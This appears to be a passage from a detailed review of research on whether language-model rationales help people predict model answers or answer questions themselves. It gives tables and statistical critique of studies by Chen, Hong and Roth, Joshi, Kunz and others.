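In the BLT example, GPT-4's rationale about pork in Casablanca would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer about pork belly. Chen and colleagues, who found this contradiction, measured how often free-text rationales from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mislead readers in this way, and whether more plausible rationales mislead them less often. They posted the study in 2023 and published a revised version in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They found practically no correlation between plausibility and correct predictions, but their test could have missed a modest correlation.

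### Scoring a rationale on related questions

For each rationale, language models wrote about ten counterfactual test inputs, in this case yes/no questions related to the original one. Readers then predicted the model's answer, or said that the rationale gave them no basis for a prediction. In the table, GPT-4's answer about pork belly is real, but the ham question and the other answers are made up.

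| Test question | Reader's prediction | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | yes | no |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni pizza in Casablanca? | yes | yes |
| Do most restaurants in Morocco serve ham? | no | no |
| Is it easy to find a café in Casablanca? | cannot tell | yes |

Simulation precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers:

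precision = correct predictions ÷ predictions made = 2 ÷ 3 = 67%.

Simulation generality measures how varied the predictable questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two predictable questions.

Chen and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. The simplest divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two questions combined, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". The pork belly and pizza questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of seven words, so their similarity is 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. The ham question shares no words with either. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.14, so generality is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86.

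The rationale "humans do not consume meat" allows predictions about more kinds of people than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it should have higher generality. It may also lead to wrong predictions about the model more often, so generality is scored separately from the accuracy of the predictions. In practice the two scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.05.

The café question counts towards neither score, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants had to answer every item. Readers could make a prediction for only about 59 percent of the questions on StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions that the BLT example comes from. A precision of 80 percent there means that 80 percent of predictions were right on the questions where readers thought they could use the rationale to make one.

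### Predicting the model, or following its argument

Readers often disagree about whether a rationale supports a prediction. In one example, a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed because the rationale doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

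To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked annotators what the rationale logically implies. Annotators had to accept its claims even when they were false. For example, given a rationale that omnivores can use chopsticks, they should predict that the model will answer that pigs can too. When the rationale left out a fact they needed, annotators could look it up online and were to assume that the model had it. Three annotators judged each question, and all had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly on a qualifying test.

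Even with these rules, agreement on StrategyQA was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The rules also leave out much of what people do when they predict a model. A user who knows GPT-4 well might doubt that it would say pigs can use chopsticks, and so predict "no", but the annotators were not allowed to do this. They also had to assume that the model's background knowledge was correct, so a model that wrongly treated pigs as herbivores would lose points even if it applied its rationale perfectly.

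Precision therefore measures whether a model sticks to its rationale more than how well people can predict it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the same measure in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, a follow-up with the same first author, but call it "consistency", which is arguably the better name.

### Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues first checked that the measure gave bad rationales lower scores. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it defend the answer it had rejected. Precision was 38.2 percent for these forced rationales and 83.4 percent for normal ones. The gap shows that annotators followed the rationales, since people relying only on their own knowledge would have done about equally well with both. But a measure that distinguishes defences of right and wrong answers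 may still miss differences between two reasonable rationales.

The main comparison covers chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations on two tasks. In the second task, the model reads a post and two replies from the Stanford Human Preference dataset and picks the more helpful reply. The table shows precision in percent.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain-of-thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
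|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the better reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 by about 5.5 points on the yes/no questions and 6.5 points on the replies. The order of reasoning and answer made little difference. Chen and colleagues had expected chain-of-thought explanations to be more precise, because the model produces its answer from them. In the table, post-hoc explanations lead by 1.2 points on the yes/no questions and chain-of-thought explanations lead by 1.3 points on the replies. (The text of the paper has these two leads the wrong way round.)

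People annotated all the yes/no questions, but GPT-4 made the predictions for the replies. On that task, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more (kappa 0.30) than people agreed with each other (0.27), but both figures are low. The high precision on this task may also have little to do with the rationales. In an example from the prompts, someone asks for help with stress and weight gain. One reply is "just hit the gym", and the other offers sympathy and detailed advice on exercise, sleep and friendships. Most people would guess which reply GPT-4 prefers without reading its rationale.

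The published version adds a comparison with human annotators, who wrote rationales for their own answers to StrategyQA questions and later answered the test questions themselves. Their rationales had a precision of 91.5 percent, against 82.8 percent for GPT-4 on the same questions. This suggests that GPT-4's precision is well below the highest achievable. But people probably remember a rationale they have just written and try to stay consistent with it, while the model answers each test question afresh. Human writers also share more background knowledge with readers than GPT-4 does, which helps readers fill in missing facts.

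### What readers could have predicted anyway

Nobody in this study predicted the models' answers without rationales, so its results don't show how much the rationales helped. Mayne and colleagues point this out, as do Hong and Roth, and both groups included this baseline in their own experiments in 2026.

Averaged over the four combinations of model and explanation type, the models answered 75.9 percent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, and their rationales had a precision of 79.8 percent. If the models were about as accurate on the test questions, a reader who ignored the rationales and looked up the right answers would have predicted the models almost as well as one who used the rationales. The test questions may have been easier or harder than the originals, so the accuracy of predicting this way could have been above or below 80 percent.

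*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes reliance on world knowledge as a general problem with simulation tests. In the study discussed here, the instructions encouraged this reliance by letting annotators search for missing facts.

### Why the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks

To measure plausibility, Chen and colleagues showed annotators a question, its correct answer and several rationales. Annotators marked "yes", "moderate" or "no" for whether each rationale justified that answer. To get a "yes", a rationale had to be easy to understand, factually correct and complete.

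Every question had four rationales, one for each combination of model and explanation type. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across these four, then averaged it over all questions. The average was +0.012 (Pearson) or +0.021 (Spearman, which uses only the rank order). Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about +0.38, so they were at least partly responding to the same qualities. Chen and colleagues conclude that rationales people prefer do not help them predict the model more precisely. This is a stronger conclusion than Hase and Bansal drew from their 2020 experiment with students, in which ratings also did not predict correct answers but they did not rule out a link.

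Comparing only rationales for the same question is sensible because it stops hard questions from distorting the result, but it leaves little variation. The four rationales came from two related models that received the same prompts, and average precision on StrategyQA differed by only 7 points between the best and worst combinations. Correlations tend to be small when the items compared are so similar.

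Plausibility and precision would very likely have been positively correlated if the comparison had included the forced rationales. They defended wrong answers, so annotators would presumably have marked most of them "no", and their precision was 45 points lower. People can therefore probably recognise the worst rationales, but they may be unable to rank the decent ones.

The precision of any single rationale is also very uncertain. If readers can use six of the ten test questions and the true precision is 80 percent, the standard error is about 16 points, more than twice the largest difference between the averages. The 2023 version of the paper claims that the weak correlation can't be explained by noise in either measure. The published version claims this only for noise in plausibility, which is more defensible.

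By a rough calculation, such noise could hide a true correlation of 0.3. Suppose the true precision of the four rationales typically varies by 10 points around their average, and each plausibility rating comes from one annotator. The correlation would then appear as only about 0.1. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average correlation would be about 0.06, so a result of 0.01 would not be especially surprising. Noise would be much less likely to hide a strong correlation. The paper gives no confidence interval, so readers can't tell how weak a correlation the study could have detected.

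Plausibility and precision also measure different things. In one of the worked examples in the prompts, a model says that an elephant weighs about one pound and so could not easily defeat a macaque. An annotator who checks the facts would rate this rationale poorly. But if the model does treat elephants as tiny, the rationale would help a reader very much in predicting what it will say about elephants and tigers. Some of the gap between plausibility and precision therefore comes from asking annotators whether a rationale is true, when the reader needs to know whether the model's other answers will be consistent with it.

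The ratings don't quite measure how convincing the rationales are. Annotators knew the correct answer and could search online, so they would often have caught a false claim in a fluent rationale. Ordinary users are less careful, and their impressions could be an even worse guide to the model than these ratings.

### Whether training on human approval would help

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several outputs and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Chen and colleagues infer that RLHF may not make rationales more precise, because people would reward plausibility. They write more bluntly on their conference poster that RLHF optimises plausibility and so might not fix the problem.

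The narrow range of rationales is less of an objection here because RLHF also asks people to choose between similar outputs for the same prompt. If their choices have nothing to do with precision, there is no obvious reason for the training to improve it. But the inference also assumes that people who give feedback reward roughly what these annotators rated. They might not if they saw answers to several related questions together and could spot contradictions. It also assumes that the weak correlation would persist as training pushed rationales beyond the range in the study.

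Training on human approval could also improve precision indirectly. If it made both the rationales and the answers more accurate, they would agree with each other more often because both agreed with the facts. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on approval to test this, and their wording ("may be insufficient") is suitably cautious. The 2024 follow-up says it is unclear whether RLHF can solve the problem.

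That follow-up, which used language models in place of human readers, trained for precision directly. GPT-4 wrote related questions for each rationale, and Claude 2 answered them consistently with the rationale. Training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on these examples raised its precision from 66.7 to 73.3 percent on the four datasets used in training, and from 76.1 to 79.4 percent on seven others.

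Training sometimes changed the model's answers while hardly changing its rationale. When asked whether one Marvel film came out after another, the model gave the same two release years before and after training, but its consistency on related questions rose from 0.06 to 0.95. This benefits users, but by making the model behave as its rationale suggests, not by describing its existing behavior better.

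Later attempts have had mixed results. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let another language model predict its answers. With planted cues, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one answer, the score for detecting whether a cue had swayed the model rose by 35 points, but accuracy on more general test questions rose by only about 2 points. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations that an AI investigator had supported with experiments, also with mixed results. Even directly rewarding predictability has not reliably solved the problem so far, so it would be surprising if human approval alone did.

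### Summaries and medical advice

A yes/no answer is easy to compare with a prediction, but nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each rationale into small points and checked which ones appeared in the model's output for a new input. For example, if a summary should include the key event and a quotation according to the rationale, but the summary of another article includes only the event, precision is 50 percent. A new input counts as predictable only if it contains every point presented as important in the rationale.

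GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles and answered health questions from a Taiwanese medical website. Six students, three per task, checked the points.

| Task | Explanation type | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

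These scores come from at most 15 rationales per row, with three new inputs each. Limpijankit and colleagues also ran a larger test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the students. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice. Chain-of-thought explanations were more precise for summaries this time, which reverses the students' result, so it is unclear from this study which kind of explanation is better for summaries.

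Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on skill than on tasks that depend on knowledge, but the instructions may account for much of the difference. For summaries, the prompt asked for abstract rationales that revealed nothing about the article, such as a plan to state the main decision, the reasons for its success and the outcome. Almost any good news summary would follow such a plan, so a reader could have predicted most of these points without a rationale. This study, too, has no baseline without rationales.

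For medical advice, the rationales covered one patient's symptoms and the model's recommended steps. GPT-4 Turbo split only 17 of 30 rationales without errors, and only 52 of the 90 new questions it wrote contained all the relevant symptoms. Limpijankit and colleagues argue that the low precision is real despite these errors, because it rose to 1.00 when the model could see its original rationale while answering. So the model can follow its earlier reasoning but often doesn't when it answers without seeing it.

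A model can be right to depart from its earlier advice. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might tell someone who has chest pain during exercise to train less hard and warm up properly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it instead. The new question still contains everything in the old one, so a reader who relied on the first rationale would wrongly predict the old advice, even though the new advice is better. To prevent this mistake, a rationale would have to include which further facts would change the advice. Neither a high plausibility rating nor a high precision score on simpler questions shows that it does.

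## Whether rationales that people rate highly help anyone answer questions

Someone reading a rationale may only want to answer a question correctly, rather than predict what the model would say about the next one. A rationale can help with either without helping with the other. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model's rationale put Capone's birth in 1888 and the start of the Harlem Renaissance in the late 1600s. The movement flourished in the 1920s, but the rationale still led readers to the right answer, which is yes.

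If the model gives the correct date in its other answers, this rationale helps people answer the question about Capone but misleads anyone who uses it to predict those answers. If the model always uses the wrong date, readers can correctly predict that it will say George Washington could have read these works too, but they would be wrong to give that answer themselves.

Ratings don't reliably show whether a rationale helps people answer questions. They reflect some large differences in usefulness, but rationales that help equally little can also get very different ratings.

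### When the reader is a classifier

*Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the rationales people prefer also help a program answer questions. GPT-2 generated a rationale for each item, then BERT was given the item with the rationale and predicted a label. One version of GPT-2 (single-task) was trained only to generate rationales, while the other (multi-task) was also trained to predict the label. Rationales written by crowdworkers served as a comparison.

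The items came from two datasets, ECQA and e-SNLI. ECQA has common-sense questions with five answer options, and each rationale justifies or refutes one option. The e-SNLI dataset adds rationales to SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Three of the researchers rated the rationales for 200 items from each dataset. For each rationale, they answered yes or no to whether it was well formed, supported the correct label, was factually correct, gave valid reasoning and added new information. The table shows the percentage of yes answers for the last four criteria, and BERT's accuracy after training on rationales from the same source. Without rationales, BERT's accuracy was 33.8 percent on ECQA and 89.8 percent on e-SNLI.

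| Source of rationales | Supports label | Correct | Valid reasoning | New information | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, single-task | 51.3 | 44.3 | 28.5 | 12.6 | 46.0 |
| ECQA, multi-task | 32.0 | 33.3 | 10.7 | 21.1 | 46.8 |
| ECQA, crowdworkers | 68.2 | 59.3 | 49.0 | 17.3 | 94.5 |
| e-SNLI, single-task | 80.7 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 1.8 | 86.6 |
| e-SNLI, multi-task | 81.3 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 1.2 | 86.3 |
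| e-SNLI, crowdworkers | 87.3 | 86.0 | 77.2 | 5.2 | 99.3 |

On both ECQA and e-SNLI, BERT did slightly better with the kind of rationale that raters judged less favorably. The raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the single-task rationales as in the multi-task ones on ECQA, but slightly preferred the multi-task ones on e-SNLI.

BERT's accuracy differs by less than one point in both comparisons, so these are closer to ties than to reversals. Still, the ECQA result shows that a large difference in ratings made no noticeable difference to BERT. The paper's title goes further than this, but crowdworkers' rationales got the best ratings for support, correctness and reasoning, and also helped BERT by far the most. The generated rationales may have been too similar in usefulness for ratings to reflect the differences, as may also have been the case in the comparison of GPT-3.5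 and GPT-4, where plausibility was almost uncorrelated with correct predictions.

Kunz and colleagues suspect that the multi-task rationales helped BERT by adding context, even when it was false. One question is how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and the option to refute is "painful memories". The single-task rationale is "Painful memories is not a feeling." The multi-task rationale is that a person who fears being embarrassed is called a bad person. This makes no sense as a reason, but "embarrassed" and "fear" might point BERT towards a better option. Kunz and colleagues did not test this. BERT may also have learned which wordings each generator tends to use with each label, which a human rater would not count as a reason.

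BERT had to train on generated rationales to learn how much to rely on them. When it had trained only on crowdworkers' rationales, its accuracy on ECQA with generated ones fell to 25.3 percent (single-task) and 23.1 percent (multi-task). Both scores are lower than BERT's score without rationales, and guessing would give 20 percent. On e-SNLI, even the BERT models that had trained on generated rationales scored about 3 points lower than BERT without any, although the raters had found valid reasoning in two thirds of the generated rationales.

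### Adding knowledge or giving away the answer

The raters found valid reasoning in only half of the crowdworkers' ECQA rationales, but the rationales raised BERT's accuracy to 94.5 percent. Label leakage probably explains much of this. For example, one crowdworker's entire case against the option "poverty" was that it is "not an appropriate option", which reveals the label to BERT without giving a reason for it.

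In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people whether crowdworkers' rationales add background knowledge that helps answer the question. They report that 88 percent of ECQA rationales do, though other figures in the paper range from 86 to 93 percent. For CoS-E, an older set of rationales for the same kind of question, the estimates range from 7 to 30 percent.

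Kunz and colleagues found new information in only 17 percent of the ECQA rationales, probably because they asked a stricter question than Sun did, and about shorter texts. Their raters saw only the part of a rationale about one answer option and looked for information that went beyond the question and that option. Sun's raters saw the whole rationale, covering all five options, and looked for helpful background knowledge. Whether raters call a rationale "informative" seems to depend on how much of it they see and how the question is phrased.

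Sun and colleagues also gave CoS-E rationales to T5, a language model trained on questions with a small number of rationales. When the rationales added knowledge without revealing the answer, T5 got 60 percent of questions right, compared with 41 percent for a version without rationales. This gain is uncertain because only 59 rationales were of this kind. When the rationales revealed the answer and added no knowledge, T5 got 89 percent right, compared with 47 percent for the version without rationales.

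Newer models write much longer reasoning, but the reasoning people prefer can still differ from the reasoning that helps a program. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models on different kinds of reasoning about questions involving time. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before answering, gave the best accuracy for three of the four. People rated it lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, while they gave summaries of the same reasoning about 4.5. Short, correct reasoning produced by an algorithm got the highest ratings but was among the least useful for training. Unlike BERT, which read a rationale with each new question, the small models learned from the reasoning during training.

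Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, found a closer match between people's ratings and the reasoning's effect on other models. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare gave higher ratings to reasoning that led other models to the same answer. However, models can agree on a wrong answer, and the ratings followed agreement between models more closely than they followed accuracy. The study also compared only four ways of producing the reasoning.

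### People's answers before and after a rationale

Joshi and colleagues had crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. Five people did this for each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. The rationales came from GPT-3 and two smaller models, T5-3B and T5-Large. The researchers chose questions that people do not already answer better than models, so that people could learn something from a rationale.

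They called a rationale "useful" if people answered incorrectly before reading it and correctly afterwards, "unsure" if people answered correctly both times, and "not useful" if people answered incorrectly afterwards. The table shows the percentages for StrategyQA, the yes/no questions that Chen and colleagues also used. Adding "useful" and "unsure" gives the share of people who answered correctly after reading the rationale.

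| Model | Useful | Unsure | Not useful | People right after reading | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 20.3 | 53.9 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| T5-3B | 18.1 | 46.7 | 35.2 | 64.8 | 56.7 |
| T5-Large | 15.1 | 40.8 | 44.1 | 55.9 | 67.0 |

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its rationales help people answer questions. T5-Large answered the most questions correctly, but people did worst with its rationales and would have got more answers right by copying its answers. With GPT-3's rationales, people did much better than GPT-3 itself.

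Joshi and colleagues describe the "not useful" rationales as misleading, but this category also includes rationales read by people who were wrong beforehand and stayed wrong. The published percentages combine the two, so they don't show whether rationales helped overall. Across the three models, 17.8 percent of the StrategyQA rationales were useful and 35.0 percent were not. If just over half of the "not useful" ones had turned a right answer into a wrong one, people would have done better without rationales. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, 15.3 percent were useful and 54.9 percent were not, so rationales would have done net harm if more than 28 percent of the "not useful" ones had misled people.

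Some rationales look misleading. Asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins, a model wrote that Atkins had recorded with 50 Cent and was known as "a good friend". Atkins is the rapper Ja Rule, and the two have a long-running feud. A rater who didn't know either fact could easily rate the rationale highly, because it is fluent and directly relevant.

### Which rated properties went with right answers

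Annotators also judged whether the StrategyQA rationales had each of eight properties, such as being grammatical, factually valid, concise or novel. Joshi and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how each property affected the chance that a person answered correctly after reading the rationale. The regression accounted for the question, the model and whether the person had answered correctly beforehand.

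No single property made much difference. Concise rationales raised the estimated chance of a right answer by about 4 percentage points compared with wordy ones, and factually valid rationales raised it by about 3. Novel information lowered it by about 4 points, although Joshi and colleagues list novelty in their abstract among the properties associated with usefulness. The estimated effects of novelty were better when it was combined with other properties, but the uncertainty around each estimate was larger than the effect itself. The pair of properties with the largest estimated benefit was good grammar and giving away the answer.

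Joshi and colleagues say that six of the eight properties are associated with usefulness, because the estimated chance of a right answer rose slightly above half when a rationale had all six. The other two were being free of irrelevant made-up material and supporting the model's label. It makes sense that supporting the label did not help, because these models were wrong on 33 to 43 percent of the questions and a rationale that argues well for a wrong answer is harmful. Yet raters often reward a rationale for supporting the label when they judge whether it justifies a prediction.

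### Using related questions to train better rationales

A rationale that teaches something should also help people answer related questions. GPT-3 wrote three kinds of related questions, and people checked them. Some rephrased the original question, some had the opposite answer, and some needed similar reasoning. For example, one original question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and its rationale gives their sizes as 68 and 85 acres. The question with the opposite answer is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Joshi and colleagues call such questions counterfactuals, but people had to answer them correctly, not predict the model's answers.

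After reading rationales from the useful group, people answered 72 percent of the rephrased questions correctly, compared with 24 percent for the not-useful group. The definitions of the groups almost guarantee this gap, because a rephrased question has the same answer as the original. The questions that needed similar reasoning are a better test of learning, and people answered only 46 and 39 percent of those correctly. Both figures are below the 50 percent that guessing would give on yes/no questions. People may have found these questions unusually hard, since both groups exclude questions people had answered correctly both times. Still, these results are weak evidence that useful rationales taught people something they could apply elsewhere.

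Joshi and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic score called GEN-U, with language models in place of people. For each related question, the score is

- 1 if the language model is wrong without the rationale and right with it,
- 0 if it is right both times,
- −1 if it is wrong with the rationale.

A rationale's GEN-U score is the most common value across the related questions. The correlation between GEN-U and usefulness to people was low, at about 0.22, but higher than the 0.035 for the model's accuracy.

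They then trained T5-Large to write rationales with higher GEN-U scores. On the 458 test questions, the share of useful rationales rose from 15.1 to 17.0 percent (about 9 more), and the share of not-useful ones fell from 44.1 to 40.2 percent (about 18 fewer). The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0 to 65.1 percent (about 9 fewer correct answers). Changes this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-3's rationales were still clearly better without this training, so using a stronger model helped readers more than optimising the score.

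### The same gap with newer language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table shows percentages.

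| Explanation | Rated helpful | Correct judgments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4 | 60.4 | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0 | 56.2 | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Full reasoning | 56.5 | 60.4 | 75.0 | 54.0 |

People most often found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments after the AI had answered, so the text did not describe the process people felt they understood.

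The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the explanations. Even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments in how often people accepted wrong answers has a standard error of about 7 points. People were also not consistently more accurate when they found an explanation helpful. With the full reasoning, they judged 56 percent of answers correctly when they found it helpful and 67 percent when they did not. With two-sided arguments, they judged 64 percent correctly when they found them helpful and 51 percent when they did not.

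In a larger study, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans from language models. The researchers told the models not to reveal any answers, which reduces the problem of leakage. People saw two plans, chose the one they expected to help more, and then were randomly assigned one to follow. They preferred the plan that led to faster and more accurate answers less than 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Plans tell people what to do rather than why an answer is right, but people may misjudge rationales similarly.

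The explanations that people rate highest are sometimes also the most useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with different kinds of help. Explanations from a language model got the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. People who saw them answered 72.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 55.5 percent for those who saw experts' explanations and 48.5 percent for those who saw only the model's answer. The model got 60 percent right, so people who saw its explanations must have rejected some of its mistakes. The highest-rated explanations may have been the most useful here because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument, whereas Palod's participants often lacked the knowledge to check a physics solution.

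## Confidence and accuracy when people read GPT-4's explanations

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could predict GPT-4 from its explanations, but did not have anyone make predictions without the explanations. Hong and Roth added this comparison in January 2026 and found that explanations made people much more confident that they could predict GPT-4, but hardly any more accurate.

### Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each

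The 28 participants were student volunteers with good English. Most used language models frequently, but only two said they knew explanation methods in depth.

In the first phase, participants saw a yes/no question from StrategyQA, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, then predicted yes or no and wrote down their reasons. They had to make a prediction even if they had no idea. In the second phase they did this again, but could also read GPT-4's explanation.

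One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because the statues have a different shape and weight and would probably get damaged. In the follow-up, someone has modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes GPT-4's objections about shape and weight, so a reader might predict that it will now say yes, although the statues could still get damaged.

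Each of the 50 starter questions had seven follow-ups, one of each kind. The table gives an example of each kind for the starter question "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" That question and the presupposition flip are adapted from Hong and Roth's prompts, and the other examples are made up.

| Kind of follow-up | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition flip | A new condition is meant to reverse the answer | If the sea were 4,000 metres higher, would the top stick out? |
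| Word substitution | A related word replaces one in the question | Would the peak of Mount Fuji stick out? |
| Changed quantifier | A word such as "all" or "often" becomes stronger or weaker | Would most of Mount Fuji stick out? |
| Added context | The question gets some background | After a week of heavy rain, would the top stick out? |
| Written by a language model (three sets) | A new, related question | Is Mount Fuji taller than the Sea of Japan is deep? |

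GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one of the last three sets, much as language models had written the test questions for Chen and colleagues. Each model was told to write a question whose answer it could confidently guess from the first answer.

### A large rise in confidence and a small one in accuracy

Mean confidence rose from 3.21, just above "moderately confident" on the scale participants saw, to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, about 5 percent of the possible improvement.

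| Kind of follow-up | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | 76 | 82 | +6 |
| Word substitution | 76 | 80 | +4 |
| Presupposition flip | 36 | 40 | +4 |
| Changed quantifier | 82 | 84 | +2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 | −2 |

According to the paper, each row of the table covers 100 questions, so explanations led to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. But each row may cover only 50 questions, which would make the gain about 7 out of 350. Fifty starter questions with seven follow-ups each make 350 questions, and 13 of the 14 accuracies in the table are even numbers, as expected with 50 questions per row.

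The gain could be due to chance whether each phase had 700 predictions or 350. If all predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 percentage points with 700 predictions per phase, and the 95 percent interval would run from about −3 to +7 points. With 350, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the interval would run from about −5 to +9. For a single follow-up type, the standard error is roughly 5 to 7 points even with 100 questions, so the ranking of the types is very uncertain.

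These intervals may be too wide, because participants predicted the same answers twice. The uncertainty in the gain therefore depends on how many predictions changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which the table doesn't show. With 700 predictions, a net gain of 15 would be hard to attribute to chance only if fewer than about 60 had changed in total, counting both directions. But predictions by the same person, or about the same starter question, tend to be similar, which makes the result less certain.

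The average gain in people's simulation accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, and two of the seven explanation types show no gain. Hong and Roth therefore overstate the result for people when they write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. Their phrase in the results section, "modest and uneven", is more accurate.

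People did especially badly on presupposition flips, where guessing would have given 50 percent. In the full question set, the model's answer changed for about 53 percent of these follow-ups, so always predicting a change or never predicting one would have been right about half the time. Perhaps participants expected the new condition to change GPT-4's answer, but it often didn't in the questions they saw. Participants also did no better than chance on the questions GPT-4 wrote, even though these were supposed to have predictable answers.

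### Other reasons for the rise in confidence

As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, participants always did the task first without explanations and then with them, and no group repeated it without them, so practice may account for part of the rise in both confidence and accuracy. If practice made participants more accurate, the explanations contributed less than 2 points to the rise in accuracy.

The written guidelines may also have caused some confusion. They describe the explanation as giving GPT-4's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but in the Oscars example the explanation is about the starter question and ends with its answer. A participant who took the guidelines literally would have confidently copied this answer, and been wrong whenever GPT-4 gave a different answer to the follow-up.

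The confidence question was also a little ambiguous. It asked how confident people were that they could "reason about" GPT-4's answer. An explanation gives them more to reason about, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean they thought their prediction was more likely to be right. Still, confidence rose by more than a full step on a five-point scale while accuracy barely changed, which suggests that many people overestimated how much the explanations had helped them.

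Other experiments with different tasks have found similar effects on confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the wording of the explanation reflected how confident the model was. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing a language model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose far more than this improvement justified.

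An explanation may raise confidence simply by adding text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave language models forecasts of a household's energy use, with or without written explanations. The explanations raised the models' stated confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo test showed that confidence rose because there was more text, regardless of its content. People may react differently, but a study like Hong and Roth's could easily include the same control by showing some participants an explanation of an unrelated answer.

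### What participants wrote about their predictions

Hong and Roth identify four patterns in participants' written reasons.

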